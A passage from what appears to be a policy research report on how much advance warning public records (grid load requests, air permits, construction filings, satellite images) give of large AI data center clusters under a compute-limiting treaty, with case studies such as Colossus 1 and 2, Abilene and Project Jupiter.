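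Both records also show why building a power plant doesn't always save time. In each original application, the developers requested a limit just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. The state calculated that the two plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 comments, it postponed its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. The developers also hadn't settled on their equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that one application listed 34 turbines of two models, "depending on availability for purchase".

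Switching to fuel cells reduced the pollution but not the need for gas. The pipeline's route crosses state trust land, and New Mexico's land commissioner refused permission in March and again in July. In May, FERC opened a full review and asked for an analysis of routes that avoided state land. The pipeline company replied that there was no workable alternative. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded in June that first power had slipped from 2027 to 2029, although Oracle was still telling investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

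The pipeline company's August filing gives a much earlier date for the gas, February 2027, but that target depends on permissions the company didn't have. Bowling's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026) reported that New Mexico's attorney general has since objected to FERC's environmental review, arguing that "Project Jupiter in its current form cannot function without the pipeline". The air permit was also unsettled. In mid-October, Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) reported that a decision expected in November might slip because independent modeling had found more pollution than the developers predicted. Two weeks later, neither the state environment department nor the hearing officer was willing to make an official decision on the timeline, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline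 for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026), but construction of the campus continued.

Oracle might not have to wait for the pipeline. *Oracle moves gas by trucks* (Stan, 2026) describes how suppliers compress gas into trailers and drive it to sites that have no pipeline yet. Deliveries kept a Utah site running for more than a year, and Oracle is considering them for Jupiter. The gas costs about four times the price at a major trading hub. A large trailer can supply a 100 MW load for about 40 minutes, so that load would need 36 trailers a day. Supplying all of Jupiter would take nearly 900 a day, which is impractical. But 100 MW can run about 75,000 H100s, or enough Nvidia GB200 racks to match about 145,000 H100s, and a company in a hurry might well pay for 36 trailers a day.

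Jupiter's air-permit applications came about a year before its original opening date in the fourth quarter of 2026. The notice grows to about 19 months if the first buildings open in mid-2027, which Thomas considers possible, and to more than three years if they open in 2029. The extra time comes from opposition and a difficult pipeline route, which a monitor can't count on elsewhere. A year is the safer assumption for a plant that needs an ordinary air permit. The bond approval would have added only about two months of notice.

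Other states approve on-site power plants faster. Ohio has a 45-day process with no public notice or hearing and no duty to consult local officials. Outsiders would learn little from it in time, though state officials would still have the application. A treaty could require each government to forward air-permit and gas-supply applications above a certain size, as it could for load requests.

### Converted cryptocurrency mines and factories

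A cryptocurrency mine already has the two things an AI developer waits longest for, a large substation and a contract for power. Its machines are no use for AI because their chips perform only one kind of calculation. The owner can keep the grid connection but has to replace the machines and add better cooling, backup power and a fast network, often in new or heavily rebuilt halls.

Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, began as a bitcoin mine. The company is converting it for CoreWeave, and OpenAI is the likely user. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) dates the start of work to November 1, 2024, from a state construction record, and then follows the site through company statements and satellite images:

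| Date | Power for computers | H100-equivalents | Months since work began |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2025 | 8 MW | 8,000 | 7 |
| December 31, 2025 | 67 MW | 65,000 | 14 |
| March 2, 2026 | 131 MW | 126,000 | 16 |
| July 3, 2026 | 262 MW | 253,000 | 20 |

The first 8 MW matters most under a strict treaty, because 8,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10^24 operations in about a day and a half. The construction record therefore gave about seven months of warning, even though the project ran late. Under a looser limit covering only clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents or more, it would have given about 16 months.

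The conversion also included a modest increase in power, and grid records of that increase could have misled a monitor. When the plan became public in November 2024, The Real Deal (2024) reported that the expansion would add 72 MW and that the transmission system would be upgraded between 2027 and 2029. Data Center Dynamics gives the site's total as 394 MW. If that includes the addition, the mine already had about 322 MW, enough for the 262 MW of computers running in July 2026 with a normal allowance for cooling. A monitor who assumed the AI cluster would start when the transmission upgrades did would have expected nothing before 2027, at least 19 months after the first AI chips began running.

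Meter readings might have provided an earlier clue, because a mine's demand falls when its owner removes the old machines. But miners also switch off when electricity is expensive or bitcoin is cheap, so a fall in demand is only a reason to look more closely. Construction records and statements to investors are better evidence. Core Scientific, a public company, announces its contracts with AI customers, but the owner of a private mine might not.

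As at Denton, Core Scientific converted a mine in Marble, North Carolina, and by May 2026 it had handed all 65 MW of the site's contracted capacity to CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026) estimates that the site holds 79,000 H100-equivalents. The company also uses 300 MW for mining at Pecos, Texas, and wants to expand that site to about 1.5 GW. The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific to Expand Pecos Campus Capacity to 1.5 GW* reports that on-site generation would supply much of the added power. The existing 300 MW could support about 430,000 H100-equivalents in GB200 racks before any of that generation was ready.

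Old factories offer a similar shortcut if their substations still work. The utility may see only a change of customer, or a new contract for the same number of megawatts. The property sale and building permits would usually be the first public signs. If the existing building is suitable, the warning could be as short as it was at Denton. According to Thomas, some developers in Wyoming have chosen existing industrial parks to avoid an 18-month state review. That review is public, so a monitor could have learned about the site from it.

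Cryptocurrency mines are easier to watch than factories because the US government has already identified 137 of them. A treaty inspectorate could keep a file on each mine and check construction records and satellite images every month. No comparable list exists for factories with suitable grid connections, but an inspectorate could make one by asking utilities which industrial customers have contracts above, say, 10 MW and have recently closed or sharply cut their demand.

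### New chips on an old connection

The grid connection is least informative when an operator replaces old chips with better ones. The site draws about as many megawatts as before but does much more computing. Scher and Thiergart's estimate that performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year implies that the same power supports about 2.6 times as much computing after two years (1.6 × 1.6).

Nvidia's recent servers have improved more slowly than that. The GB200, which began shipping in quantity in early 2025, provides about 1.9 times as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as the H100 server, which went on sale in late 2022. That is an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year. At this rate, computing on the same connection grows about 1.7-fold in two years.

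The comparison covers only one change of generation, and developers who train with less precise numbers may gain more. A reasonable range for two years is therefore 1.7 to 2.6 times. Underestimating a cluster is more dangerous than overestimating it, so a monitor should plan on 2.6.

These gains depend on the building. On a 50 MW connection with efficient cooling, an operator could replace about 38,000 H100s with air-cooled B200 servers equivalent to 60,000 H100s. GB200 racks would raise that to about 72,000, but only in a building with liquid cooling and enough power for each rack. In an ordinary data center, a single eight-chip H100 server would use all the power available to a rack, so the owner would have to rebuild the power and cooling systems before installing many AI chips.

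That kind of rebuilding can leave a public record. At Denton, for example, Core Scientific registered a $110 million project to turn the interior of an existing building into a data hall. Work was due to begin on September 1, 2026, and finish on May 31, 2027. Epoch AI had found the record by late August, so the record gave at least nine months' notice of about 19,000 more H100-equivalents.

If the new servers fit the old racks and cooling, the operator may not need a construction permit. The first evidence outside the company could then be the chip order, perhaps six months before delivery, which may not name the site. Utility files might show nothing, even after the new chips are running.

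An owner that replaces AI chips already has an AI data center, so a treaty inspectorate should know about the site, but its records could become outdated. A site that was below a limit on computing capacity when inspectors last visited could be above it two years later without drawing more power. Operators would have to report planned chip replacements in advance, and inspectors would need to count chips on a regular schedule.

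### How much capacity takes each route

Only on-site generation has a published estimate. Haubert (2026), in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, reports that the energy data company Enverus expects on-site plants to serve 22.5 GW of new US data center demand between 2026 and 2030, about 36% of the capacity the country is expected to add. This averages 4.5 GW a year, which is plausible given that Thomas's forecasts imply between 2 and 10 GW will start up in 2027.

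The share that never files a load request is probably smaller than 36%. The forecast covers all data centers, including those that do no AI work, and some of them will file load requests while their power plants are being built. The forecast could also be too high if many projects face opposition like Jupiter's. For planning, it is reasonable to guess that a quarter to a third of new US capacity will start on its own power. No similar estimate is available for other countries.

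Denton and Marble together hold about 332,000 H100-equivalents, so converting existing sites is clearly a large enough route to matter to a treaty. But two sites are too few to estimate the total at converted sites. To measure the share, a researcher would have to go through a list of operating AI data centers and record what each site was before.

There is no good figure for chip replacement either, because published counts of new data centers leave it out. As a rough illustration, if owners replaced all the H100s on 1 GW of existing connections with GB200 racks, they would add about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Adding that much capacity at a new campus would take roughly 480 MW, and the developer would normally have to file a load request.

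## Telling real projects from speculative requests

Most load requests never lead to an AI cluster. A developer can request power at a site it may never buy, or request it at five sites and build at one. A monitor who treated every request as a warning would spend most of their time on data centers that nobody will build. Monitoring requests would also miss the clusters that start up without one.

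### How many requests there are

Texas has published the most figures. According to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, large customers had asked ERCOT for 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW by November 2025. The total passed 410 GW in April 2026 and reached about 498 GW by late July, nearly six times the state's record demand of about 85 GW. ERCOT says data centers made nearly 90% of the requests.

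Knuhtsen and colleagues judge 311 GW of the 410 GW April total to be "phantom" data center demand. That leaves about 99 GW, or 24%, so a monitor following up these requests would find no real project behind about three of every four megawatts. The remaining share is smaller for data centers alone, which accounted for over 87% of the total, or about 357 GW. Subtracting the 311 GW leaves about 46 GW, or about one megawatt in eight.

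The 311 GW comes from SemiAnalysis's own tracking of projects, which outsiders can't easily check, but ERCOT's records are consistent with it. ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, sorted the requests on file by whether they qualified for Batch Zero, the first round of ERCOT's new batch studies:

| Status on July 28, 2026 | Projects | GW | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifies for the most advanced group ("base load") | 150 | 65 | 430 MW |
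| Qualifies, group not yet decided | 49 | 25 | 510 MW |
| Qualifies for a share of the capacity the study finds | 127 | 114 | 900 MW |
| Had a study, but sent no computer model in time | 47 | 20 | 430 MW |
| No qualifying study | 315 | 274 | 870 MW |

The most advanced group of projects totals between 65 and 90 GW, depending on how ERCOT sorts the undecided ones. This range is close to SemiAnalysis's 99 GW, and either amount would roughly double the load on the Texas grid.

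Projects without a study aren't necessarily speculative. ERCOT's staff told its board that some may be waiting in a transmission provider's backlog, according to New Project Media. Size is not a reliable test either. Projects without a study are on average twice as big as the most advanced ones, but this could be because speculators request more power or because newer campuses are larger.

Very little of the requested power is in use. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of ERCOT's reports, gives 9,042 MW approved to energize and 3,883 MW observed operating in March 2026, or 2.2% and 0.9% of the 410 GW requested. Developers filed most of the requests after 2024, and few of those projects could have opened yet, so these percentages aren't success rates. To measure a success rate, ERCOT would have to follow all the requests from one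 year until each project had opened or dropped out.

Counts for a single utility can also differ widely. The Texas utility Oncor reported 650 requests totaling 273 GW (Lloyd, 2026, *House State Affairs Interim Hearing on Data Centers*). Data centers accounted for 384 of those requests and 255 GW. A month later, according to Kahrl and Frick, Oncor had more than 180 GW in its queue. The two figures probably cover different stages of the process. A monitor comparing utilities would first need to know what each one counts as a request.

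### Several requests for one cluster

Many Texas requests appear to come from large cloud companies shopping among several sites, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Knuhtsen and colleagues say experienced developers normally hold land in multiple places. If local opposition grows, a developer often withdraws before the formal vote, abandons the first grid request, and builds the cluster in a friendlier jurisdiction.

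Suppose a company files five requests for 300 MW each but intends to build only one campus. The utilities record 1,500 MW of requests, five times the real demand. One of the sites will almost certainly get a cluster, but each request has only a 20% chance of becoming a data center, so a monitor who assessed them separately might dismiss all five as unlikely. The monitor should record them as a single project, using the earliest date any of the sites could start, and keep all five on file until the company commits to one.

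Grouping the requests depends on knowing who is behind them. Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires Oncor's customers to disclose duplicates, and PJM checks its utilities' submissions for them. A developer could still file through separate companies, and two rival developers could each file for a site they hope to lease to the same tenant, without knowing of each other's requests. Texas is now asking for some of the documents that would expose these links. In a presentation to state regulators, ERCOT (2026) lists ownership records and organizational charts as possible evidence of affiliation, and a contract with the end customer as possible proof that the project has one. A national government could compare such records across utilities, which no single utility can do.

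### How one industry list performed

Developers' announced dates are another way to judge which projects are real. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* tested a list from IIR Energy, a commercial data provider, dated September 8, 2025. It contained 168 projects totaling 11 GW that were due online by June 30, 2026. Only 5.5 GW came online on time. Projects added to the database after September 8 brought another 5.3 GW online.

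SynMax says that 10 GW came online, but the published figures for on-time and later-added projects add up to 10.8 GW. With either total, about half of the capacity that opened was missing from the list less than ten months earlier.

Projects missing from this list are a much bigger problem for a monitor than late ones. A late project wastes some effort but gives the monitor more time to act. A monitor who relied on the list would have had under ten months' notice of half the new capacity, with no time left to work out what each site was for.

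The result doesn't show that load requests would have failed in the same way. IIR's list is a commercial product, and a project added to it in late 2025 could have been in a utility's files for years. Someone with access to those files could settle this by checking when each added project's developer first requested power.

SynMax ran the test to promote its own forecasts, which give the earliest, median and latest date each site could be finished. Twelve projects, totaling 2.2 GW, had listed dates before SynMax's earliest date, and all but one, a 30 MW facility, were late. A monitor could use the same check to decide which announced dates to ignore. The check wouldn't find the missing projects, although SynMax says its weekly monitoring eventually found most of them.

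### The dispute over 2026 delays

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW of data centers due to open in the United States that year was under construction. Other outlets turned this into a claim that half of the year's data centers faced delay or cancellation. The same month, SynMax reported that developers of nearly 600 projects, totaling over 30 GW, had once claimed 2026 dates, but it now expected about 200 of them, totaling around 10 GW, to open that year.

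Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that these counts include projects that were never credible, such as Data City, a proposed 5 GW campus in Texas that was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026. There has been no news since the announcement, and satellite images show no work on the site. They also say Sightline's construction figure is far too low, because the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's own 2026 forecast changed by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build and by less than 5% for sites that other firms build and lease out.

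SemiAnalysis is probably right that many of the "canceled" megawatts existed only in press releases. But the small revisions to its forecast prove little until the year is over, because a steady forecast can still be wrong. The September list also shows real delays. Of the 5.5 GW that missed its date, at most 2.2 GW had a date that SynMax considered impossible from the start, so at least 3.3 GW had a feasible schedule and still slipped.

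SynMax's numbers need some caution too. Its *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress*, published early in 2026, forecast that the year would fall at least 4 GW short of a 22.6 GW target, for a total of at most 18.6 GW. By April, SynMax's figure was about 10 GW. SynMax may have changed what it counts, but a monitor should not treat either number as firm. Both companies sell forecasts, so each has a commercial reason to call other people's data unreliable.

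The early-2026 post also reported that 79% of projects due in 2027 showed no land clearing. SynMax treats this as a sign that many of the dates are placeholders. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because sites with their own power take 13 months to build on average, and a developer working at that pace could clear land as late as November 2026 and still open in 2027.

People disagree partly because they mean different things by "on schedule". Tom's Hardware describes a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle is building for OpenAI, with delivery due in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots, only one with signs of building work. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle both said work was on schedule. If the buildings are equal in size, one would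 have about 140 MW, enough for more than 100,000 H100s. An investor could fairly call the campus late if only one building opened in 2026, but that building would already matter under any of the proposed treaties.

### Checking requests one step at a time

Despite their dispute, SynMax and SemiAnalysis both trust commitments and physical progress more than announcements. Knuhtsen and colleagues start to take a project seriously once it has at least two of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits, and preferably all three. They also look for orders of equipment with long delivery times, because these orders require deposits.

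ERCOT is now applying a similar test to hundreds of projects at once. On August 3, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers in the connection process, and ERCOT stopped approving new data centers of 75 MW or more for energization until the audit finished. The pause held up 17 data centers and cryptocurrency sites that had completed every other step, with a combined eventual demand of 6,608 MW. ERCOT's checklist varies with how advanced a project is. That checklist and SemiAnalysis's criteria suggest six checks, listed roughly in the order the evidence usually appears.

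Site control is the earliest evidence that a project is real. ERCOT accepts a deed, a lease, a purchase agreement or an option to buy the land later. An option can be cheap, so site control adds only a little confidence, but asking for it costs the monitor almost no time because Texas developers have to show it near the start of the process. Land records can also reveal a buyer not named in the load request.

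A deposit adds somewhat more evidence that a project is real. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that Batch Zero developers must post $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500 MW site. That would deter a landowner with no financing. But by Thomas's estimate of what an AI data center earns, it is less than two days' revenue from the finished site, so a large company could afford deposits in several places. Waiting for the deposit shortens the warning by perhaps three months if the utility collects it early, and by much more if it is due only with the final agreement.

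The signed connection agreement is the strongest evidence in the utility's own files that a project is real. By the time it is signed, the engineers have finished their studies, and the developer has accepted a schedule and a share of the cost. In its audit, ERCOT also asks some developers to swear that they have told the utility to start building. However, a monitor who waits for a signed agreement can lose a year or two of warning.

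Equipment orders make a project even more credible, especially if the delivery schedule lists the site. For more advanced projects, ERCOT's checklist covers equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, and purchase orders can serve as proof. Big companies sometimes place these orders before they sign a connection agreement, so checking for them may not add any delay. However, equipment bought in bulk can still go to another campus.

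Permits can describe a site in detail, but they are weaker evidence that anyone will build it. SynMax finds that developers file for permits on projects that never start construction. An approved permit is better evidence than an application, but a monitor who waits for approval typically loses a few more months of warning, or longer if neighbors object.

SynMax calls land clearing the first "skin-in-the-game" signal. An outsider can confirm it without anyone's cooperation, but by then the only warning left is the time it takes to build and install the cluster.

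The table applies these checks to two invented projects. The first has an ordinary four-year connection. The second has the faster study and flexible service described earlier, and its cluster is working in month 24. The confidence levels are rough judgments of how many projects that reach each step will become working data centers.

| Evidence | Rough confidence | Warning left, ordinary connection | Warning left, fast connection |
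|---|---|---|---|
| Data center load request alone | 1 in 8 | 51 months | 24 months |
| Site control | 1 in 5 | 50 months | 23 months |
| Deposit | 1 in 3 | 48 months | 21 months |
| Signed agreement | 2 in 3 | 27 months | 12 months |
| Equipment orders | 4 in 5 | 26 months | 20 months |
| Permits | 5 in 6 | 23 months | 17 months |
| Land clearing | 9 in 10 | 21 months | 16 months |

On the fast project, the developer orders equipment and clears land before signing the agreement, so a monitor who waited for the steps to happen in the usual order would recognize the project four months after clearing began. Real projects also depart from that order. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Cloudburst, a planned 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, whose developer announced an unrealistic opening date in February 2025, before it had many of its approvals. Construction began in November 2025, and the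 county approved the project in April 2026. The checks therefore work better as a running score than as steps a project must pass in sequence, and a low score is not a reason to stop tracking a project.

Failed paperwork is also weak evidence that a project is speculative. ERCOT reviewed 290 of the computer models that developers submitted to show how their sites would behave on the grid, and found only about 18% acceptable at first. Most of the developers whose models failed presumably made mistakes or left things out, and ERCOT gives them 24 days to fix the problems.

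Unlike a voluntary survey, the audit has a penalty for not responding, because ERCOT can disqualify a Batch Zero project that doesn't answer. When Texas agencies ran a voluntary survey of data center operators' water and electricity use, only 28 companies answered. ERCOT also plans to inspect some sites due to start before April 2027. By early December, its *Large Load Integration* page had the questionnaires and sworn forms but no results. ERCOT plans to file its report on December 10. If it publishes how many projects passed each check, a monitor could replace some of the guesses in the table, though only construction will show which of the projects that passed were real.

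Smaller sites get less scrutiny. In April, ERCOT counted 157 data center and cryptocurrency projects of at least 25 MW but less than 75 MW, totaling about 8,766 MW. The average project is 56 MW, enough for about 43,000 H100s. The Batch Zero checks do not cover these projects, and the energization pause did not stop them. ERCOT is sending their developers a separate questionnaire about effects on local communities.

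### How forecasters discount requests

Utilities need to know how much of the requested power they will actually have to supply. In PJM, each utility proposes an adjustment to the regional forecast for its large loads. State regulators and an outside consultant can review the proposals, and PJM checks for duplicates and makes its own changes before adding them to the forecast. Kahrl and Frick describe four common discounts:

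- The *probability factor* is the chance that the project will come online.
- The *utilization rate* is the peak demand a site actually reaches, divided by the amount requested.
- The *ramp rate* reflects how long a site takes to reach its full demand.
- The *delay factor* is the number of months by which projects run late on average.

A hypothetical 500 MW request with a 40% chance of completion and a 70% utilization rate would eventually add 500 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 140 MW to the forecast. If the site's demand grew steadily and took four years to reach its full level, the forecast would include 70 MW two years after opening. A nine-month delay factor would move these amounts nine months later.

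These discounts make sense for a utility because its errors on different projects partly cancel out, but they would mislead a monitor who applied them to a single site. The site in the example will draw either about 350 MW, which could run about 270,000 H100s, or nothing, so the discounted figure of 140 MW doesn't match either outcome. A monitor should use the probability to decide which requests to check first, but estimate the possible cluster's size from the full request. The monitor should also leave out the delay factor and plan on the earliest plausible date.

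Some forecasters instead count a project only once it has reached a certain milestone. ERCOT, for example, uses its sorting of Batch Zero projects in its load forecast, and has recommended delaying the forecast until the audit is complete. Milestones suit a monitor better because each project is either counted in full or left out, and the list shows the evidence for including it.

Even after speculative requests are discounted, the list is still long. PJM's 2026 forecast still adds 39 GW of large loads by 2030 to a system that peaks at 154 GW. That is enough power for about 300 clusters of 100,000 H100s, although not all of those customers will be AI sites. Even if every speculative request could be identified, there would therefore be far more real sites than inspectors could visit under Scher and colleagues' limit of 20 challenge inspections a year.

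### Early alarms and reliable ones

Oncor's 384 data center requests can show what a monitor gains and loses by waiting. Suppose that one in eight becomes a data center, making 48 real sites, and that all 48 pass every check. With the confidence levels above, the workload and the warning on an ordinary connection would be:

| When the monitor investigates | Investigations | Of which false alarms | Warning |
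|---|---|---|---|
| At the load request | 384 | 336 | 51 months |
| At the signed agreement | 72 | 24 | 27 months |
| At land clearing | 53 | 5 | 21 months |

Waiting until the agreement is signed avoids 312 investigations but shortens the warning by 24 months. Waiting until land clearing avoids only 19 more and shortens the warning by another six months. If an investigation is expensive, the signing is therefore a good time to begin one on an ordinary project, since more than two years of warning remain.

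A first inquiry can take much less work than an investigation. A government could require every developer to name its intended customer, its other requests and its earliest possible start date when it files. A small office could check 384 forms, even if seven in eight turn out not to matter. It could then ask for contracts and purchase orders as projects advance, and save inspections for sites where the documents conflict or construction has begun. Passing these checks would show only that a site is real. The site would still need monitoring once it opened, because its owner can decide to train a model long after the building is finished.

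Fast projects need a different rule. ERCOT's audit will take about four months from the governor's order to the report. If a monitor began a similar review when the fast project's developer signed its agreement, it would finish with only eight of the remaining twelve months left. A request should therefore get a full check at filing if it asks for flexible service, includes a plan for on-site generation or has an unusually short ramp schedule. These requests will produce more false alarms, but waiting for better evidence could use up most of the warning.

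## Warning times worked out for actual and typical sites

Public records are detailed enough to date most construction steps at five large American campuses: xAI's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in Memphis; OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas; Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana; and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana. Warning times range from a few months to about four years, depending on the site and on which record a monitor starts from.

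### Colossus 1 and the 122 days

The head of the Greater Memphis Chamber pitched the city to Elon Musk by video on March 10, 2024, according to Surrett's *Behind the Musk deal*. This is the earliest dated contact between the two sides. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to April 24, when a new road appeared beside a former Electrolux factory. The chamber announced the project on June 5.

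Very few people knew about the project before it was announced. Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024) reports that officials at the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), had signed nondisclosure agreements, and that city council members learned of the project the night before the announcement or the same day. At the press conference, the chamber's head would not give the location.

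The date of xAI's power request is not public. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2024), which opposed the project, cites a July 9 MLGW presentation to the council that described a request for 150 MW, so the request probably came between March 10 and July 9. Sink (2024), MLGW's general counsel, wrote on August 1 that the engineering studies were finished and that federal law kept their results confidential. Neither MLGW's board nor the city council had to approve the request, so outsiders also had no local vote to watch for.

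The cluster started long before most of the grid power arrived. Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 H100-equivalents were running by August 11, 2024, and 100,000 by September 2. According to MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), the factory's old substation could supply 8 MW immediately and 50 MW from August 1. The Memphis television station WREG reported that this upgrade cost only $760,000. The first 25,000 chips needed about 35 MW plus cooling, so they could have run entirely on the factory's existing connection.

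Gas turbines on trailers supplied much of the rest. They began to appear in June, and by September there were at least 18, enough to power an estimated 50,000 homes. MLGW equates 150 MW with 100,000 homes, so the turbines could produce roughly 75 MW. With the 50 MW from the substation, xAI had about 125 MW, close to the 130 MW that 100,000 H100s need.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies MLGW, approved the 150 MW request in November, according to E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power ‘world’s largest supercomputer’*. By then, the cluster had been running for more than two months. Fortune (2025) reported in January that xAI was still using temporary generators while it waited for the substation that would deliver the power. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) dates the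 full connection to May 1, 2025. A monitor who expected the cluster to start when the new substation did would have been almost nine months late.

The same thing happened when xAI expanded the site. Its second request, for another 150 MW, was still under review in January 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the cluster had grown to 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 17. The substation for that request did not look connected in satellite images until February 2026.

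xAI's claim to have built Colossus 1 in 122 days is the company's own. In xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company says that others had told it to expect 24 months. Counting back 122 days from September 2 gives May 3 as the start, nine days after the road work that Epoch AI found. The claim is roughly accurate for the work of turning an empty factory into a cluster. It leaves out the construction of the factory, which came with 785,000 square feet of floor space, air conditioning, a cooling tower and heavy electrical feeds. It also leaves out nearly two months between the pitch to Musk and the start of the count, and the eight months xAI then waited for its full grid supply. From the pitch to the new substation took 417 days.

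xAI says it then doubled the cluster in 92 days. The two figures add up to 214 days, but the same page gives 276 days from ground-breaking to 200,000 chips. About two months fall outside both of the advertised intervals.

### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is in another existing building in Memphis, near the Mississippi border. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing beside the building to February 28, 2025. In a public update on May 5, MLGW (2025) said that xAI had made an initial request for 260 MW, which the utility never studied. The two had since discussed loads from 260 MW to 1.1 GW, and MLGW was still waiting for a final request. On July 22, MLGW (2025) said it was supplying about 0.5 MW to the site and was not powering the supercomputer.

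Three months later, Colossus 2 had a working cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, or 278,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI dates the cluster to about October 19 from satellite images and matches it to a description in a company securities filing. The power came from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had bought a former power plant in July. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the plant is six miles from the data center and that its first seven turbines total about 245 MW.

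An air-permit application gave about a year's notice of Project Jupiter in New Mexico, but Mississippi required no air permit here at first because, according to Scientific American, the state let portable turbines run for up to a year without one. To predict the cluster, a monitor would have had to connect a building in Tennessee with a power plant in another state, and would have had only three months after the plant's sale to do so.

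Formal grid requests therefore gave no warning of Colossus 2. The unfinished request gave at least five and a half months' warning to anyone who took it seriously, but its size could have led them to underestimate the site. By June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site's computers could draw 946 MW, more than three times the initial request. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists grid power only at the older site.

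Musk's announcements were a poor guide to both the date and the size. In a legal notice, Earthjustice (2026) quotes a January 2026 post in which Musk called Colossus 2 operational and the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world." Epoch AI estimates that by then the site's first cluster had been running for three months and the site had 239 MW of computers.

### Abilene and New Carlisle

At Abilene, land clearing for the first two buildings began on May 31, 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The first Nvidia racks arrived in June 2025, and Building 1 was fully working by about September 26, with 127,000 H100-equivalents.

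The first two buildings could run on an existing 200 MW substation on the site, which dates from 2022 and was expanded in 2024. The load request for it is not in the public record, but it can't be later than 2022, nearly three years before OpenAI's cluster. That interval is of little use as a warning, because it is hard to see how anyone reading the request in 2022 could have recognized a future OpenAI site. The campus's larger 1 GW substation did not look complete until July 2026, ten months after Building 1 started.

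An application for an air permit gave a later but clearer sign. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that the developer, Crusoe, applied in January 2025 to build gas turbines at the site. That was eight or nine months before Building 1 was fully working, but about seven months after land clearing began. The turbines weren't finished until January 2026.

A strict treaty would make the relevant date earlier. About 55 of the racks that began arriving in June 2025 equal 10,000 H100s, and technicians could have had that many running by July or August. Epoch AI's dates can be wrong by months even at a site this closely watched. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI moved one Abilene milestone back by almost two months and another by about four in April 2026, after a post by Oracle showed that less of the campus was running than Epoch AI had thought.

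The warning time at New Carlisle depends heavily on the starting date. By Epoch AI's dates, the first buildings were operating 16.5 months after land clearing began. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months, so by about April 2025. That later start may be when work on the buildings themselves began. If April is right for first operation, Epoch AI's date of June 23, which rests on an assumed installation time, was about two months late, and land clearing gave about 14 months of warning.

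Amazon must have approached the utility some time before clearing the land, but we don't have the date. According to WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject*, a weaker source, the search for a site began in late 2022. A load request filed then would have come about two and a half years before the first chips were running.

### Hyperion

Hyperion is the only one of the five that has not started operating, so its warning time is based on a forecast. Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center* reports that Meta contacted Entergy Louisiana, the regional utility, in January 2024 to look for a site that could support gigawatts of demand. In July, local leaders approved financing terms without fully disclosing Meta's involvement. Meta announced the project on December 4, and site work began on December 20, according to Epoch AI's data.

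Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* still listed the campus as under construction on November 27, 2026. Its forecast has the first computing capacity arriving in January 2028, four years after Meta first contacted Entergy. Computing may start earlier, because the first entry is already 3.7 million H100-equivalents and Meta would probably have smaller clusters running before then. At other sites, Meta has put chips in tents while the permanent buildings went up.

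Slow approval does not explain the four years. SynMax's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that approval was much more efficient than is typical in PJM or ERCOT because a single utility and the state's utility commission supported the project. But the campus is very large, and Entergy needs new power plants to serve it. Data Center Map's *Meta Hyperion Campus* reports that the utility applied to build 2.23 GW of gas-fired capacity. Such an application helps a monitor because a utility has to justify new plants to its regulator and can hardly do so without mentioning a single customer that needs gigawatts, though the project's code name, "Project Sucre", would not have identified Meta.

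### The five campuses compared

The table gives the warning from three possible starting events, rounded to about half a month. Each figure assumes the monitor recognized the site on the date of the event, so it is the most warning that event could have given. The last row shows when officials would have had to begin a six-month response to finish it before the first cluster started.

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Abilene | New Carlisle | Hyperion |
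|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First power request or filing | Between March 10 and July 9, 2024 | Initial request before May 5, 2025; no final request by then | Load request missing; air-permit application January 2025 | Missing | January 2024 (first contact with utility) |
| First public knowledge | June 5, 2024 | By May 5, 2025 | Missing | Missing | December 4, 2024 |
| Ground-breaking | April 24, 2024 | February 28, 2025 | May 31, 2024 | February 9, 2024 | December 20, 2024 |
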